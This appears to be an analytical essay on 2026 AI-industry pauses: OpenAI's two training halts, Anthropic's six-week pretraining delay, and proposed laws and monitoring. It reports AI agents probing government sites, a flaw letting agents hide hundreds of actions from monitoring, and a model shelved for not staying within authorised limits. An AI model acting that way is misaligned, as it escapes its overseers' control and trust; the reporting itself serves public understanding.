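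OpenAI's next pause, its second in three months according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, was broader than the first but even shorter. OpenAI stopped both reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models, then resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, it had its own agents attack its defences, fixed the faults they found and cut off internet access. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found other flaws earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes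 frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

At the end of September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due for release in October, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 by late November, so customers waited a few weeks longer for a new model.

Governments mostly provided forums for discussion. After President Trump met President Xi in September, the United States announced that the two countries would have a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and a continuing dialogue. The announcement included no limit on training in either country. On 29 September, American companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed an accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and not enforceable in court.

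### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's delay in November is a better test of whether a company can choose to slow down, because no accident forced it. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November in a second essay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data. The company wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what people intend. Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

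Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were to follow. But smaller research projects continued and would make up for part of the delay, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical of Anthropic's announced delay. Only Anthropic knows when it had planned to start and when it will start. It had already told investors about the delay in October, in the documents for its stock market listing, and it released new models on 22 September and 9 November. The article still accepts that Anthropic moved the date, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. That is a fair judgement, but rivals could see only an announcement, which shows why the laboratories find it difficult to trust each other's pauses. In models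 of racing, restraint depends on rivals being able to see it.

The same commentary contains the best evidence that a company loses ground by waiting. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release between February and June. In October Amodei wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result.

| Step in 2026 | What it changed | How long it lasted | Did rivals gain? |
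|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's weaker pledge | Wording, since no pause was under way | No end date | No |
| Anthropic holds back Mythos | Pace of release | About four months | Yes, by Amodei's account |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Wording | No end date | No |
| OpenAI's August pause | Pace of its largest models | Two weeks, or slightly longer for the largest run | No clear gain |
| Amodei's first essay and the replies | Wording, with a promise to admit evaluators | No end date | No |
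| OpenAI's September pause | Pace, then the form of training, without internet access | 11 days | Too short to tell |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | Pace of release | Under two months, until its successor | Unclear |
| White House accord and US–China dialogue | Wording | No end date | No |
| Anthropic's training delay | Pace | At least six weeks | Too early to tell |

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI's September pause began, but it must have prepared the release long before, so the release is not something Anthropic gained from the pause.

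### Can the companies stop, or only pause?

On one reading, these events refute the claim that nobody controls the race. OpenAI stopped its most valuable work twice, and Anthropic delayed a major project even though its February policy would probably have let it continue. Investors didn't seem to mind. After disclosing the delay, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on 19 November in the largest stock market listing in history. Its shares rose about 7 per cent on the day of Amodei's essay, although index funds also had to buy them that day.

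On the other reading, companies pause training only for as long as they can without falling behind. No pause lasted longer than the few months that separate the American laboratories. A company with a three-month lead can stop for six weeks and still be ahead, but if it stops for six months, it will be behind.

Short pauses are consistent with both readings. OpenAI says it resumed because it had repaired its defences, not because rivals were catching up, but an 11-day repair doesn't show what the company would do about a problem that took a year to fix. Anthropic may provide a better test, since Amodei said it would extend the delay if its security was not good enough by January. If it stayed paused for longer than its lead while others continued, the determinist reading would look much weaker. If it restarted with the same problem unsolved because a rival was about to overtake it, the determinists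 would have been right about competitive pressure.

The companies' requests for laws suggest that they don't trust themselves to hold back alone. In his second essay, Amodei called for compulsory audits and for giving government the power to block training or releases. OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with each company proving its safeguards before crossing the next threshold. OpenAI has also suggested monitoring the pace with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely next tokens, so a falling figure is a sign of progress.

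David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large laboratories can afford to comply with such rules and small ones can't. The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic hopes its example will lead competitors to adopt better practices, but by racing it also leads them to race. Both complaints may be fair, but neither shows that a law would fail.

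By early December Congress had passed nothing. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) counted eleven weeks since the first essay without new laws or real enforcement. In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write that California's proposals included emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in laboratories. They think it is premature to give up on legislation.

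A rule that applies to every new model would slow the race far more than a single pause. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. These are the longest delays each measure could cause, if nobody made any progress while waiting:

| Measure | After one generation of models | After five |
|---|---|---|
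| Anthropic's single delay | 42 days | 42 days |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | 14 days | 70 days |
| A legal wait of 60–90 days | 60–90 days | 300–450 days |

The real delays would be shorter, because people could keep working on the next model without the new one's help.

Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at 6 to 12 months at most. If only American companies had to wait, and Chinese ones kept their present speed, the longest delays would erase that lead after two to six model generations. Chinese laboratories would probably slow down somewhat too, since they learn from American models, but nobody knows by how much. A law that kept slowing the race after the lead ran out would therefore need China to accept similar limits, or Americans to accept losing their lead.
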